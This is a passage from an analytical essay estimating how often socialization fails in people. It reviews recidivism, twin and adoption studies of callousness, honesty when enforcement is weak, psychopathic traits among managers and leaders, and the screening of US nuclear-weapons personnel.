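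That pattern suggests that what happens inside prison matters. It is weaker evidence than the individual studies, because Norway and Texas differ in many ways besides job training and people were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

Keeping people out of prison may help some of them too. Norway began letting some offenders serve short sentences at home with an electronic tag. Andersen and Telle's *Electronic monitoring and recidivism. Quasi-experimental evidence from Norway* found that this lowered the share of people who reoffended, but not the intensity or severity of their reoffending. The estimated effects were strongest for people who had never been to prison and had not recently been unemployed, possibly because the tag let them keep a job and a reputation they would have lost in prison. But the differences between groups could be due to chance. The overall result is also somewhat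 uncertain, because trends before the change were unstable and courts seem to have started giving more people sentences that qualified for a tag.

### Treatment and help after release

Psychological treatment is easier to test because researchers can assign prisoners to it at random. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu, Perry and Fazel, 2021) pooled 29 such trials with 9,443 participants. Overall, treatment reduced the odds of reoffending by 28%. If half of untreated prisoners reoffend, about 42% of treated prisoners would.

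Most of this benefit may not be real, because small trials are more likely to be published when their results are good. When Beaudry and colleagues excluded the smaller trials, the odds ratio rose to 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.11. In the same example, the reoffending rate would be about 47%, with an interval from 40% to 53%. Psychological treatment may therefore help a little or not at all, and a large average effect is unlikely. Therapeutic communities, in which prisoners live together and help run the program, did better, with an odds ratio of 0.64.

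According to a Norwegian study described in *Preventing recidivism after imprisonment* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2025), risk assessments rely on past convictions, drug use and behavior in prison, and often ignore mental health, relationships, motivation and support during the return to society. The neglected factors plausibly influence reoffending, but the study doesn't establish how much reoffending would fall if prisons and probation services addressed them.

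Work is the most obvious candidate for reducing reoffending. Mohn and Crowo found much higher reoffending among people registered as unemployed, and the link with work grew stronger with age. But in England and Wales, the share of former prisoners with a job six months after release rose from 14.0% in 2020–21 to 31.1% in 2023–24, and the general reoffending rate also rose over that period. This doesn't prove that jobs don't help, because the courts were recovering from the pandemic and most people in the reoffending figures had not been in prison. Still, employment among former prisoners can rise sharply without a visible fall in the national reoffending rate.

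### Correcting a failure late

Most people who go to prison don't return, but prison and treatment account for only some of that. Many would have stopped offending anyway as they got older, as many people with antisocial personality disorder do. Others stay out because they are under supervision or have become better at avoiding the police. Experiments that can separate these explanations mostly find that prison and treatment have small effects. The main exception is the Norwegian judge study, which is also the best evidence that late correction can sometimes work well, at least for people who lacked a job and whose cases were borderline enough for the choice of judge to matter.

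Those people probably don't have the most severe failures of socialization. A man with a dozen violent convictions will go to prison whichever judge he gets, so random assignment of judges can't be used to measure what prison does to him. And as with the Boston men who stopped offending, a clean record after prison doesn't show that a man's values have changed.

Correction also reaches only those whom the authorities have caught. Of the 53,385 residents of Norway punished in 2019, 30% (about 16,000) offended again within three years and were punished again. Among the other 5.27 million residents, 2.1% (about 111,000) committed a punished offense in the same period. If Norway had completely reformed everyone it punished in 2019, the number of people who committed a punished offense in the next three years would have fallen by only about an eighth. Many of these offenses were minor, and some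 of the 111,000 had been punished before 2019, so reforming every past offender would have achieved more. Even so, a society that relied on correction alone could act only after each new offender had done harm.

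## Whether failure occurs despite a normal upbringing

To support the claim that socialization fails in about 1% of people "despite a normal upbringing", we would need to know what share of adequately raised children grow up with a lasting disregard for others. Rates of psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder and violent convictions don't measure this, because they include people regardless of how they were raised. Court and prison records cover people only after something has gone wrong, and rarely show whether the problem began at home.

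Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of the missing number. Let *P* be the overall failure rate, *a* the share of children raised adequately, and *R* the ratio of the failure rate among the other children to the rate among adequately raised ones. The rate among adequately raised children is then

$$p=\frac{P}{a+R(1-a)}.$$

Suppose that *P* is 1% and that four in five children grow up in adequate homes. If failure is twice as common in the other homes, the rate in adequate homes is 0.83%. If it is six times as common, which is the ratio found in Sweden for children of parents convicted of violent crimes, the rate is 0.5%, and children from adequate homes still account for 40% of all failures. Six is probably too high, because those parents passed on genes as well as a home life. "Four in five" is a guess, and people disagree about what counts as adequate.

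### Two cohorts that come close

*Impact of family childhood adversity on risk of violence* (Adjei, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025) grouped 9,316 children from a British study, born between 2000 and 2002, by their exposure to poverty, parental mental illness, domestic violence and parental drinking up to age 14. The largest group, 43% of the cohort, had experienced little of any of these. At 17, 5.0% of that group said they had carried or used a weapon in the past year, and 17.2% had had some contact with the police. The figures were 6.1% and 20.0% for the whole cohort, and 8.6% and 27.8% for those who had lived with both persistent poverty and poor parental mental health.

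If every child had the low-adversity group's rate, weapon involvement would fall by less than a fifth. Adjei and colleagues' own adjusted estimate is about a third (interval 15% to 46%). So the hardships in the study don't explain most of the trouble these teenagers got into. But much of that trouble was minor, such as once carrying a knife for protection or being stopped and questioned by the police. The link with hardship was stronger for arrests, where the adjusted odds were almost six times as high in the group with both poverty and poor parental mental health. The grouping also ignored whether parents were affectionate or consistent, so some of the low-adversity homes may not have been good ones.

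Swedish adoption records provide a closer test of this. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,254 full siblings, born between 1950 and 1980 to parents with a history of psychiatric disorder, suicidal behavior or crime. In each family, the parents raised at least one child and another family adopted at least one other. The adoptive parents had passed careful screening, and 5% of the adoptive couples had a record of crime, compared with 42% of the biological couples.

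By the end of 2020, 26.1% of the adopted siblings had a conviction for a violent or property crime, compared with 34.0% of those who had stayed with their biological parents. At any given age, an adopted person's chance of a first conviction was about a third lower than that of a sibling who had stayed. The pattern was similar among full siblings, where the younger children usually left, and half-siblings, where the older ones usually did. This suggests that the difference didn't depend mainly on whether parents kept the easier children or gave them up.

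About 26 in every 100 people who grew up in these screened homes were convicted of a crime. That isn't the failure rate for a normal upbringing, because Liao and colleagues deliberately chose biological parents with serious problems, and some of the children spent their first years with those parents. A single conviction for theft at 19 also doesn't show a lasting disregard for others. The comparison still gives a sense of scale, since moving to a much better home was associated with about eight fewer convicted people in every 100.

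### What twins can separate

A harsh parent may have a callous child because harshness makes children callous, because the two share genes, or because a callous child makes a parent harsher. Researchers use twins to separate some of these possibilities. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual method. Identical twins share all their genes, fraternal twins share about half of the genes that differ between people, and both kinds normally share a home. The method divides the variation in a trait into a genetic share *A*, a shared-environment share *C* and a remainder *E*. *C* covers everything other than genes that makes twins alike, such as their home, school and neighborhood. *E* covers whatever makes them different, including separate friends, illnesses, luck and measurement error.

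If *r*<sub>MZ</sub> is the correlation between identical twins and *r*<sub>DZ</sub> the correlation between fraternal twins, then

$$r_{MZ}=A+C,\qquad r_{DZ}=\tfrac{1}{2}A+C.$$

Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives the genetic share, and the other shares follow:

$$A=2(r_{MZ}-r_{DZ}),\qquad C=r_{MZ}-A,\qquad E=1-r_{MZ}.$$

For example, if identical twins correlate at 0.73 and fraternal twins at 0.39, the genetic share is 2 × (0.73 − 0.39) = 0.68, the shared environment accounts for 0.05, and 0.27 is left over. The method assumes that parents and teachers treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do treat identical twins more alike in those ways, the formulas count some of the effect of upbringing as genetic.

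These formulas describe ordinary variation, but severe failures are extreme cases. The psychologist Essi Viding and her colleagues therefore started with seven-year-olds whose teachers rated them as highly callous and unemotional, then checked how extreme their twins were. Suppose the callous children average two standard deviations above the mean, their identical twins 1.46, and their fraternal twins 0.78. The twins are then 73% and 39% as extreme, and the same formulas give 0.68 for genes and 0.05 for shared environment.

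Viding estimated the genetic share at 0.67 and the shared-environment share at 0.06, according to Tuvblad and colleagues. The interval for the shared environment runs from −0.23 to 0.35, so the study doesn't rule out a share of a third. Among children who were both antisocial and callous, the genetic share was 0.81. Among those who were antisocial but not callous, the genetic share was only 0.30 and the shared-environment share was 0.34. The intervals for the two groups overlap, but the results suggest that antisocial behavior depends more on the home when the child isn't callous.

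Later studies attribute between 36% and 78% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits to genes, according to Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*. They analyzed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins in England and Wales. Applying the formulas to their correlations gives these rough shares:

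| Age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The estimated effect of the shared environment on callousness is not always close to zero. Part of that effect may come from the ratings, because a mother who rates both her children generously makes them look alike. Takahashi and colleagues also estimated each child's underlying level of callousness across all four ages. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the variation in that level and experiences the twins did not share for 21.7%, which leaves less than 2% for the shared environment. Genes accounted for only 43.6% of the variation in how callousness changed over the years. Such changes were common, since children's scores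 at 7 correlated at just .31 with their scores at 16.

Tuvblad and colleagues' own results were very different. In 1,189 Swedish five-year-old twins, genes accounted for 25% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits and the shared environment for 48%. Preschool teachers did the rating, and the same teacher may often have rated both twins, which could have inflated the estimate for shared environment. The home may also matter more at five, before children have much choice over their friends and surroundings, but one study of this size isn't enough to establish that.

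Researchers can estimate that a trait has a high genetic share without knowing which genes are responsible. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth* cites Viding and a colleague for the point that researchers have not linked any particular gene to the development of psychopathy.

### Adopted children and their two families

The Early Growth and Development Study follows American children who joined their adoptive families, on average, a few days after birth. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* (Pisano, Muratori and colleagues, 2017) describes two analyses of 561 of these families. Fearless birth mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months and more callous at 27 months. Birth mothers with a history of antisocial behavior also tended to have more callous toddlers. These women did not raise the children, so the most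 likely explanations are genes and conditions during pregnancy.

The researchers also watched the adoptive parents get their 18-month-olds to tidy up toys. When the parents praised and encouraged the child a lot, the birth mother's antisocial history made much less difference to how callous the child was at 27 months. Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, write that positive parenting can "knock out" the inherited effect, at least at this early age.

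"At this early age" is a serious limitation. A two-year-old who shows little guilt or affection is not a psychopath, and many such children change. Children also influence their parents. Hyde and colleagues describe another analysis of the same families in which a trait of the birth parents predicted the child's anger at four and a half. That anger predicted hostility from the adoptive parents when the child was six, which predicted worse behavior at seven. Parents influence their children too, since harsh parenting and callous behavior each predicted later increases in the other between 27 and 54 months.

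The best adoption evidence on adults is again Swedish. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* (Jami, Hammerschlag and colleagues, 2021) includes a study of 18,070 adoptees by the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and colleagues. Adoptees with a criminal biological parent had 1.5 times the odds of a criminal record. If 10% of adoptees without such a parent had a record, about 14% of those with one would. A score for risks in the adoptive family, such as crime, divorce or a parent's death, also predicted criminality.

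Both genes and home therefore seem to matter, but the study doesn't show which matters more. Screening keeps most criminals from adopting, so adoptive parents' crimes can explain few of the adoptees' criminal records. Jami and colleagues also warn that agencies don't place children at random, which may make a child's biological and adoptive families more alike than random placement would.

Kendler and colleagues found no interaction between the two risks. A low-risk home made a criminal record less likely for people with criminal biological parents by about as much as for everyone else. In the toddler study, a warm home gave extra protection against callousness to children at inherited risk. These results are compatible because crime in adults and callousness in two-year-olds are different outcomes.

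### Evidence that upbringing matters

In the 1940s, the psychoanalyst Karpman thought that only about 15% of psychopaths had an inborn defect and that experience had produced the rest. If he was right, severe failure after a good upbringing should be rare, and most psychopathic adults should report terrible childhoods.

de Ruiter, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits*, pooled 47 studies with 12,737 participants. Overall maltreatment correlated with psychopathy at .20, which means it accounted for about 4% of the variation. Neglect had a correlation of .21, physical abuse .19, emotional abuse .15 and sexual abuse .10.

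The link between maltreatment and psychopathy was weaker for the traits closest to a missing conscience. Maltreatment correlated at .22 with the antisocial part of psychopathy, which includes juvenile delinquency, but at only .11 with the emotional part, which includes callousness and lack of empathy. Emotional abuse correlated with the emotional part at .07, which could be due to chance. De Ruiter and colleagues had expected emotional abuse in particular to go with coldness, on the theory that children numb themselves to survive it. Neglect had a higher correlation with the emotional part, at .13.

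Most of these studies asked adults to recall their childhoods, and psychopathic people lie more than most. One exception used court records of abuse or neglect before age 12. The 652 people in those records later scored higher on the PCL-R than 489 matched controls. Court records avoid relying on memory, but they can't separate the effects of abuse from those of genes, because a violent father may both hit his son and pass on a violent temperament.

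Studying identical twins avoids that problem, since a difference between them can't come from inherited genes. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021) compared 109 pairs of identical twins, mostly teenagers from poorer neighborhoods in Michigan. The twin who had more conflict or less warmth with a parent tended to be more callous. An earlier study of the same sample found the same pattern when the twins were 6 to 11.

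This is good evidence that parenting has some effect, but not proof. Many of Dotterer and colleagues' findings disappeared when one person described the parenting and another described the child. A mother who finds one twin cold may report more fights with that twin. The colder twin may also have provoked the harshness. In a British study that Dotterer and colleagues cite, differences in discipline at age 7 were correlated with differences in callousness at that age, but did not predict them at age 12.

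The clearest test of cause and effect comes from Bucharest, Romania. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how researchers there recruited 136 institutionalized children at an average age of 22 months and drew names from a hat to decide which would go to trained foster families. According to *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, children assigned to stay in institutions were 7.2 times as likely as the fostered children to score above a cut-off for callousness at age 12. Among boys, callousness depended a lot on how their caregivers had responded when they were upset at age three and a half.

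However, the average scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. The foster homes may have helped mainly the few children who would otherwise have become very callous. The ratio of 7.2 is imprecise because so few children scored above the cut-off. An institution is far worse than an ordinary poor home, so the trial shows that severe deprivation can make children callous, but not that a kind home prevents callousness in a child who would have developed it in an average one.

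Parenting programs are a better test of improvements within the normal range. Most try to break a cycle in which a child has a tantrum, the parent gives in or lashes out, and the child learns that tantrums work. Hyde and colleagues review several trials with lasting benefits. Fast Track, an American program that began in the 1990s, supported families and schools throughout the elementary years and reduced criminal convictions in adulthood. The Family Check-Up, which starts with toddlers, reduced problem behavior in several randomized trials. In one analysis, it helped children whose genes put them at high risk of conduct problems but made no difference for those at low genetic risk.

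According to the same review, the programs don't work for every family, some of the benefits may fade, and the effects may be too small to bring the most callous children into the normal range.

### What heritability leaves room for

Heritability measures how much of the variation between people in a particular population is associated with genetic differences. If every parent in a country taught children equally well that hurting people is wrong, that teaching would explain none of the differences in callousness between the children, and heritability would be high. It would be high even if the average child was kind only because of that teaching.

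Some genetic effects work through parents. Hyde and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which children's genes accounted for more than 40% of the variation in how harshly their parents treated them. If a child's inherited bad temper provokes harshness and the harshness makes him callous, a twin study attributes the callousness to genes, even though a more patient parent could have prevented it. Twin studies also count the effects of parenting that differs between siblings as nonshared environment, not shared environment. In a study of Michigan twins, callousness was less heritable when parents were warm and involved.

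A small shared-environment share can also hide a large effect on rare outcomes. Suppose that callousness follows a bell curve and that the top 1%, those more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, count as failures. Let *h* be the quality of the shared environment in standard deviations from the average, and call it the home for short, although it includes the school and neighborhood. The failure rate in such a home is

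$$P(\text{failure}\mid h)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33+h\sqrt{C}}{\sqrt{1-C}}\right).$$

The table uses three values for the shared-environment share: 5%, which is close to Viding's result, 26%, from mothers' ratings at 16, and 48%, from the Swedish five-year-olds. A much better or much worse home is two standard deviations from the average. About one home in 44 is at least that good, and the same proportion are at least that bad.

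| Shared-environment share | Much worse home | Average home | Much better home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.85% | 0.2% |
| 26% | 6.4% | 0.34% | 0.005% |
| 48% | 9.6% | 0.06% | below 0.001% |

Even with a share of only 5%, failure is about 12 times as common in the worst of these homes as in the best. A small share does mean that differences between existing homes explain few of the existing failures. If every home became average, the overall rate would fall only from 1% to 0.85%. Making every home as good as the best would cut it to 0.2%, but few parents could manage that, and the calculation assumes that a better home helps every child equally.

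If the shared environment matters as little as Viding's study suggests, socialization fails nearly as often in ordinary homes as in general, and the 1% base rate is a fair rough estimate for them too. If the shared environment matters as much as it seemed to among the Swedish five-year-olds, failure in an ordinary home is very rare. Takahashi and colleagues' estimate for callousness that lasts from age 7 to 16 supports a small effect of shared environment, and lasting callousness is closer to severe failure than a preschool teacher's rating of callousness is. But most callous children do not become psychopathic adults.

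### A psychopath raised kindly

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that training alone will give AI systems a conscience, predicts that a psychopath raised with abundant positive reinforcement would still be a psychopath. Parents spend years praising and scolding their children, he argues, yet twin and adoption studies find that a shared home barely affects adult behavior. He also doubts that he came to care about his own children's suffering by being punished for breaking rules. He thinks psychopaths may simply find different things pleasant and unpleasant, or feel them less strongly, without having anything broken in them.

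Viding's results fit this well, and so does the weak link between maltreatment and the emotional side of psychopathy. In another analysis of the Michigan twins, genes explained almost all of the association between harsh parenting and callousness, although the environment explained about half of the association between parental warmth and callousness. Parenting programs also seem to work least well for the children Byrnes has in mind.

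The Swedish adoptions don't fit Byrnes's claim about adults. The adopted siblings were between 40 and 70 years old when the study ended, and a better home was associated with clearly fewer convictions. The adopted men had also scored higher on army tests at 18, both for intelligence and on a psychologist's rating of emotional stability and leadership. Byrnes could reply that a criminal record isn't psychopathy, and that a good home may keep a callous man out of court without making him care about anyone. The study can't rule that out, because the registers don't measure remorse.

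His paradise is also outside the range of homes that twin studies cover. They show the effects of ordinary differences between parents, and very few ordinary parents come close to the ideal. The most direct test so far is the American adoption study, in which inherited risk led to callousness mainly in toddlers whose adoptive parents used less positive reinforcement.

Byrnes is probably right that kindness alone won't do much to change a psychopath, if the word means a teenager or adult who already feels no remorse. But his prediction is too strong if it includes babies whose genes put them at high risk, because some of them would not become callous in a warm home. Others probably still would, but nobody has followed enough well-raised, high-risk children into adulthood to know how many.

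## How people behave when enforcement is weak or their power is great

Psychopathy surveys, diagnoses and conviction records all describe people who live among police, courts and neighbors, and most of these people couldn't do enormous harm if they tried. Outcomes might be worse without enforcement, because people who behave well only for fear of being caught would have no reason to continue. They might also be worse if people had great power, since even a rare kind of bad character could then ruin millions of lives.

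### Lost wallets

The economist Alain Cohn and three colleagues tested honesty under little enforcement, using over 17,000 wallets in 40 countries. Research assistants walked into public and private institutions, said they had found a wallet, and left it with an employee. The researchers then counted how many recipients contacted the owner. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), reports that in virtually all countries people were more likely to return wallets with more money in them.

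According to the University of Michigan School of Information, people reported 40% of wallets with no money, 51% of those with a small sum (about $13) and 72% of those with a large one (about $94). The gap between the last two figures overstates the effect of the larger sum, because the researchers tried that sum in only three countries. The Economist says it raised the rate there by about ten percentage points, so people in those countries must have reported around 62% of the wallets with the small sum.

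Most of the 299 Americans whom the researchers surveyed wrongly predicted that people would keep the fuller wallets more often, and professional economists did no better. If fear of getting caught were all that kept people honest, more money should have tempted more of them to keep the wallet. Cohn and his colleagues think instead that people care about the owner and don't want to see themselves as thieves. A variation of the experiment supports the first motive. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that recipients were more likely to write to the owner if the wallet contained a key, which is worthless to anyone else.

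Enforcement was weak in this experiment but not absent. The recipients were at work, and the person who brought in a wallet might remember a clerk who kept it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, adds that the research assistant had visibly chosen not to keep the money, which may have prompted the recipient to be honest too. Someone who is alone when they find a wallet on the street doesn't have that example. The researchers counted messages to the owner, but a person can send a message and still keep some of the cash.

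The experiment gives only a loose upper limit on dishonesty. About 28% of recipients did not report the wallets with the most money, which held $94. But 60% did not report the wallets with no money, which offered little to steal, so much of the failure to report must have been forgetfulness or laziness. The share who kept the $94 on purpose could be anywhere from almost nothing to a quarter, and the share who would keep $94,000 is unknown.

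### Seven months without police

Denmark lost its entire police force in September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested the police, deported about 2,000 officers to concentration camps, and made no attempt to replace them. Trolle (1945), in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"), describes a rise in crime that autumn and a growing number of robberies by November.

The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes later compared how different types of crime changed after the arrests. Robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to more than a hundred, and thefts reported to insurance companies increased tenfold or more, but embezzlement and fraud hardly seem to have increased. Andenaes pointed out that an embezzler's victim usually knows who did it once he discovers the loss. A cashier who emptied the till in 1944 would still have lost his job and faced a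 court, whereas a masked robber had little to fear with nobody looking for him.

The crimes that stayed rare were therefore not necessarily the ones people felt worst about. They were the ones where some enforcement had survived.

The tenfold rise in robbery is also compatible with nearly all Danes behaving as before, much as 1% of Swedes can account for most convictions for violence. Suppose there were 150 robberies a month for seven months, or about 1,000 in all, and a different pair of men committed each one. That makes 2,000 robbers in a city of more than 700,000 people, or less than 0.3%. The real number was probably lower, since some men must have committed more than one robbery. Theft may have involved more people.

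The war itself accounts for some of the rise. Robberies in Copenhagen had already increased from about ten a year in 1939 to ten a month in 1943, while the police were still at work. Insurance claims do not depend on police records, but it is also easier to invent a burglary when there are no police. Recorded crime can mislead in other ways too. *Forråelsen. Kvinder, sædelighed og kriminalitet i Danmark under 2. Verdenskrig*, a study of sexual crime in wartime Denmark, attributes the rise in recorded child abuse to a 1933 penal code and to police work that uncovered more cases.

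Police strikes are shorter tests, and their results are mixed. When the Montreal police walked out for a day in October 1969, people robbed banks and looted shops. But the sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl examined police strikes in 11 American cities and found no consistent effect on reported crime. Strikes often leave supervisors or outside forces on patrol, so they remove less enforcement than the Germans did. Victims also may not report crimes to a department on strike.

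In the wallet study, Cohn and his colleagues exposed thousands of people to one small temptation they hadn't sought, and most people were fairly honest. Robbery in a city without police is different because the people most inclined to rob can do it as often as they like. A society of mostly honest people can therefore still need police to stop the few who would rob repeatedly.

### Psychopathic traits among managers

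Managers have more power than most people, and popular books have claimed that many of them are psychopaths. The best direct evidence comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), which assessed 203 managers and professionals whom seven American companies had picked for management training. Eight of them (3.9%) scored at least 30 out of 40 on the PCL-R, the cut-off for psychopathy. That rate is well below the pooled 12.9% for employees of organizations but several times the rate in ordinary community samples. But 80% of the sample scored between 0 and 3.

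With only eight cases, chance alone gives the 3.9% a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%. The comparison group is weaker still. Babiak and his coauthors converted their scores to the scale of the screening version and found that 3% of the managers reached its cut-off of 18, against 0.2% of an American community sample. That sample had 514 people, so 0.2% is one person. (The conversion is also slightly puzzling, because a score of 30 converts to exactly 18, and all eight managers should have stayed above the line.)

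Babiak, a consultant to the seven companies, did all the scoring himself. He had up to two years of notes on some of the people he rated, far more than most raters have. But no second rater checked his judgments, and he knew how the people he was rating behaved at work. He also left out two items about crime that didn't apply and scaled up the scores on the rest. The companies chose who took part, so the sample doesn't represent managers in general.

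*The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, calls the evidence that psychopathy is more common in business "tentative". It also says that people with high psychopathy scores tended to hold higher positions, but the data don't support this. The correlation between score and rank was .02. Of the nine people who scored at least 25, two were vice-presidents and two were directors. The paper lists none of the nine as a president or chief executive, although the sample included 21 people in those roles.

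Colleagues rated higher scorers better for communication (a correlation of .33) and strategic thinking (.30), but much worse for being a team player (−.71) and for management style (−.49). Their bosses also gave them poorer performance reviews. The companies had these ratings and reviews on file and still invited them into programs for future leaders. During the study, two of the high scorers were put on probation, and both took legal action against their employers. Babiak and colleagues conclude that charm can hide poor work. These companies had formal enforcement, but the people in charge didn't always use it.

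A newer meta-analysis, reported in Hedrih (2026), *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, also found that people with more psychopathic traits do their tasks worse, help their colleagues less and do more things that damage the organization.

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 studies and found what they call a weak relationship between psychopathic tendencies and leadership. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that people with these tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders" but that nothing suggested every executive suite was full of psychopaths. The average combines different results for men and women. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the three researchers write that women are penalized for acting in stereotypically male ways, while selection fails to screen out men with psychopathic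 tendencies. Because the studies measured tendencies, they don't show what share of leaders are above a clinical cut-off.

A weak relationship can still matter at the extremes. Suppose that psychopathic traits and success in reaching power both follow bell curves and have a correlation *r*, and that the 1% of people more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean on the traits count as psychopathic. If leaders are on average *m* standard deviations above the mean in success, the share of leaders who count is roughly

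$$1-\Phi(2.33-rm).$$

For the most successful 1% of people, *m* is about 2.67. If the correlation is 0.1, a value chosen only to illustrate "weak", about 2% of them would be psychopathic. For the top one in 10,000, *m* is about 3.96 and the share is 2.7%. On these assumptions, very few leaders would be psychopaths, but the rate at the top would be two or three times the base rate. Babiak's numbers suggest a larger excess. On the screening scale, 5.9% of his managers reached the lower cut-off of 13, about five times the 1.2% in the community sample, and the gap was wider at the cut-off of 18. But these figures are based on only a handful of people.

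### Malevolent people in power

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that the harm a bad leader can do matters more than a doubling of the rate at which socialization fails. By "malevolent" they mean people high in psychopathy, narcissism, manipulativeness and sadism. They argue that some of these people want power badly and have advantages in getting it, because they lie easily and don't mind destroying rivals. Once in power, they face few of the restraints that limit everyone else. Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as likely examples, and they fear that future technology could give such a person more control for longer.

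Suppose 1% of people would badly abuse whatever power they had. If a shop manager can seriously harm ten people, appointing a manager at random causes an expected 0.1 victims. If a dictator can seriously harm ten million, choosing one at random causes an expected 100,000 victims, a million times as many, even though the failure rate is the same.

The historical evidence is harder to interpret than the arithmetic. No clinician assessed Stalin for psychopathy, and inferring a dictator's personality from his crimes risks circularity if that personality is then used to explain them. The list of examples also leaves out ruthless people who gained power but did little damage because courts or colleagues stopped them. Fanatical belief can also lead to mass murder without any personality disorder. Most of the people who ran the camps and carried out the purges were presumably not psychopaths, so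 a tyrant needs many helpers who were successfully socialized by ordinary measures.

These objections weaken the claim that malevolent personality is the main cause of such disasters, but they don't much affect the narrower point that a rate of 1% or 2% is far too high for a position of unchecked power.

### Who may handle nuclear weapons

The United States has screened and monitored the people who work with its nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program since the Cold War. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), an official reviews each candidate's background investigation, health and personnel records, and qualifications, then interviews the candidate. Everyone takes drug tests, and people in some command and control positions can also face random polygraph tests about espionage. The official and others must then watch each person's behavior for as long as that person stays in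 the job.

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, lists nine requirements for a personnel program, including US citizenship, a medical evaluation and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons". The program covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016. A separate program with the same requirements covered another 36,464 Air Force security staff.

The physician Herbert Abrams collected the Defense Department's figures on permanent removals. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives them for every year from 1975 to 1990, of which these are a selection:

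| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1982 | 105,288 | 5,210 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1988 | 82,736 | 2,294 | 2.8% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The yearly share ranged from 2.6% to 5.0% and averaged about 4%, among people who had already passed the initial screening. At 3% a year, the program would remove about a quarter of any group over ten years if no one left for other reasons.

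Most removals had little to do with a missing conscience, so the overall removal rate, though several times the prevalence of psychopathy, does not measure how often socialization fails. Over the 16 years, 30% of removals were for drug abuse, 11% for alcohol, 20% for mental, physical or character traits that might make someone unreliable, 15% for poor attitude or motivation, and 8% for negligence. The remaining 16% were for courts martial, serious convictions and contempt for the law, the category closest to a failure of socialization. That is about 0.65% of the people in the program each year, and some of them may have been removed over a single incident in a bar.

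*Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), a declassified report to the president from the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, confirms the 1988 total. It attributes more than 65% of that year's removals to physical problems or unsuitable patterns of behavior but doesn't separate the two, so the figure may include both a sailor with a bad heart and one who threatens his shipmates.

Removal also depends on what the authorities look for. Abrams attributes most of the decline after 1983 to the military's drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy, introduced in 1981, which deterred drug use. Soldiers in 1986 probably didn't have much better values than soldiers in 1978.

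Many exclusions don't last. In 2016, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff who had earlier been removed from the program or rejected, and 2,628 of them (83%) regained their eligibility. Some had medical problems that had since healed. The old rules could also disqualify a person whose work had suffered after hypnosis. Some commanders temporarily suspended people for every off-base medical appointment, however minor, because inspectors might fault them otherwise. The Air Force's nuclear command later ended automatic suspension before appointments, according to Barksdale Air Force Base.

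The program removed 1,900 people over the course of 1990, many of whom were not unstable in any ordinary sense. That figure therefore doesn't support Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The number of unstable people the program missed could have been larger or smaller than 1,900.

### A murderer with a certificate

The program missed some people. In July 1989, Tommy Metcalf, a technician on the missile submarine *Alaska*, answered an advertisement placed by an elderly couple and suffocated them both in their home. Metcalf held a current certificate of reliability. His job was in the "critical" category, for people who could cause the launch of a nuclear weapon together with others. The navy later reviewed his records and reportedly found nothing wrong with the way it had screened him.

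The most troubling detail is that the screeners apparently followed the procedure and still found no sign of what Metcalf would do. If they had skipped a step, the navy could have told them to be more careful. According to Abrams, the procedure did not at the time include standardized psychological tests or an interview designed to judge emotional stability. Something this rare would be hard to predict even with good tests, and a calculating person can behave well through an interview.

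Constant observation is supposed to catch problems that interviews miss, but it relies on people speaking up. The navy said that six months after Metcalf's crime, Shyam Drizpaul, another certified technician from the same base, shot and killed two shipmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this and said he was a victim too. Investigators learned that Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

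### Needing more than one person

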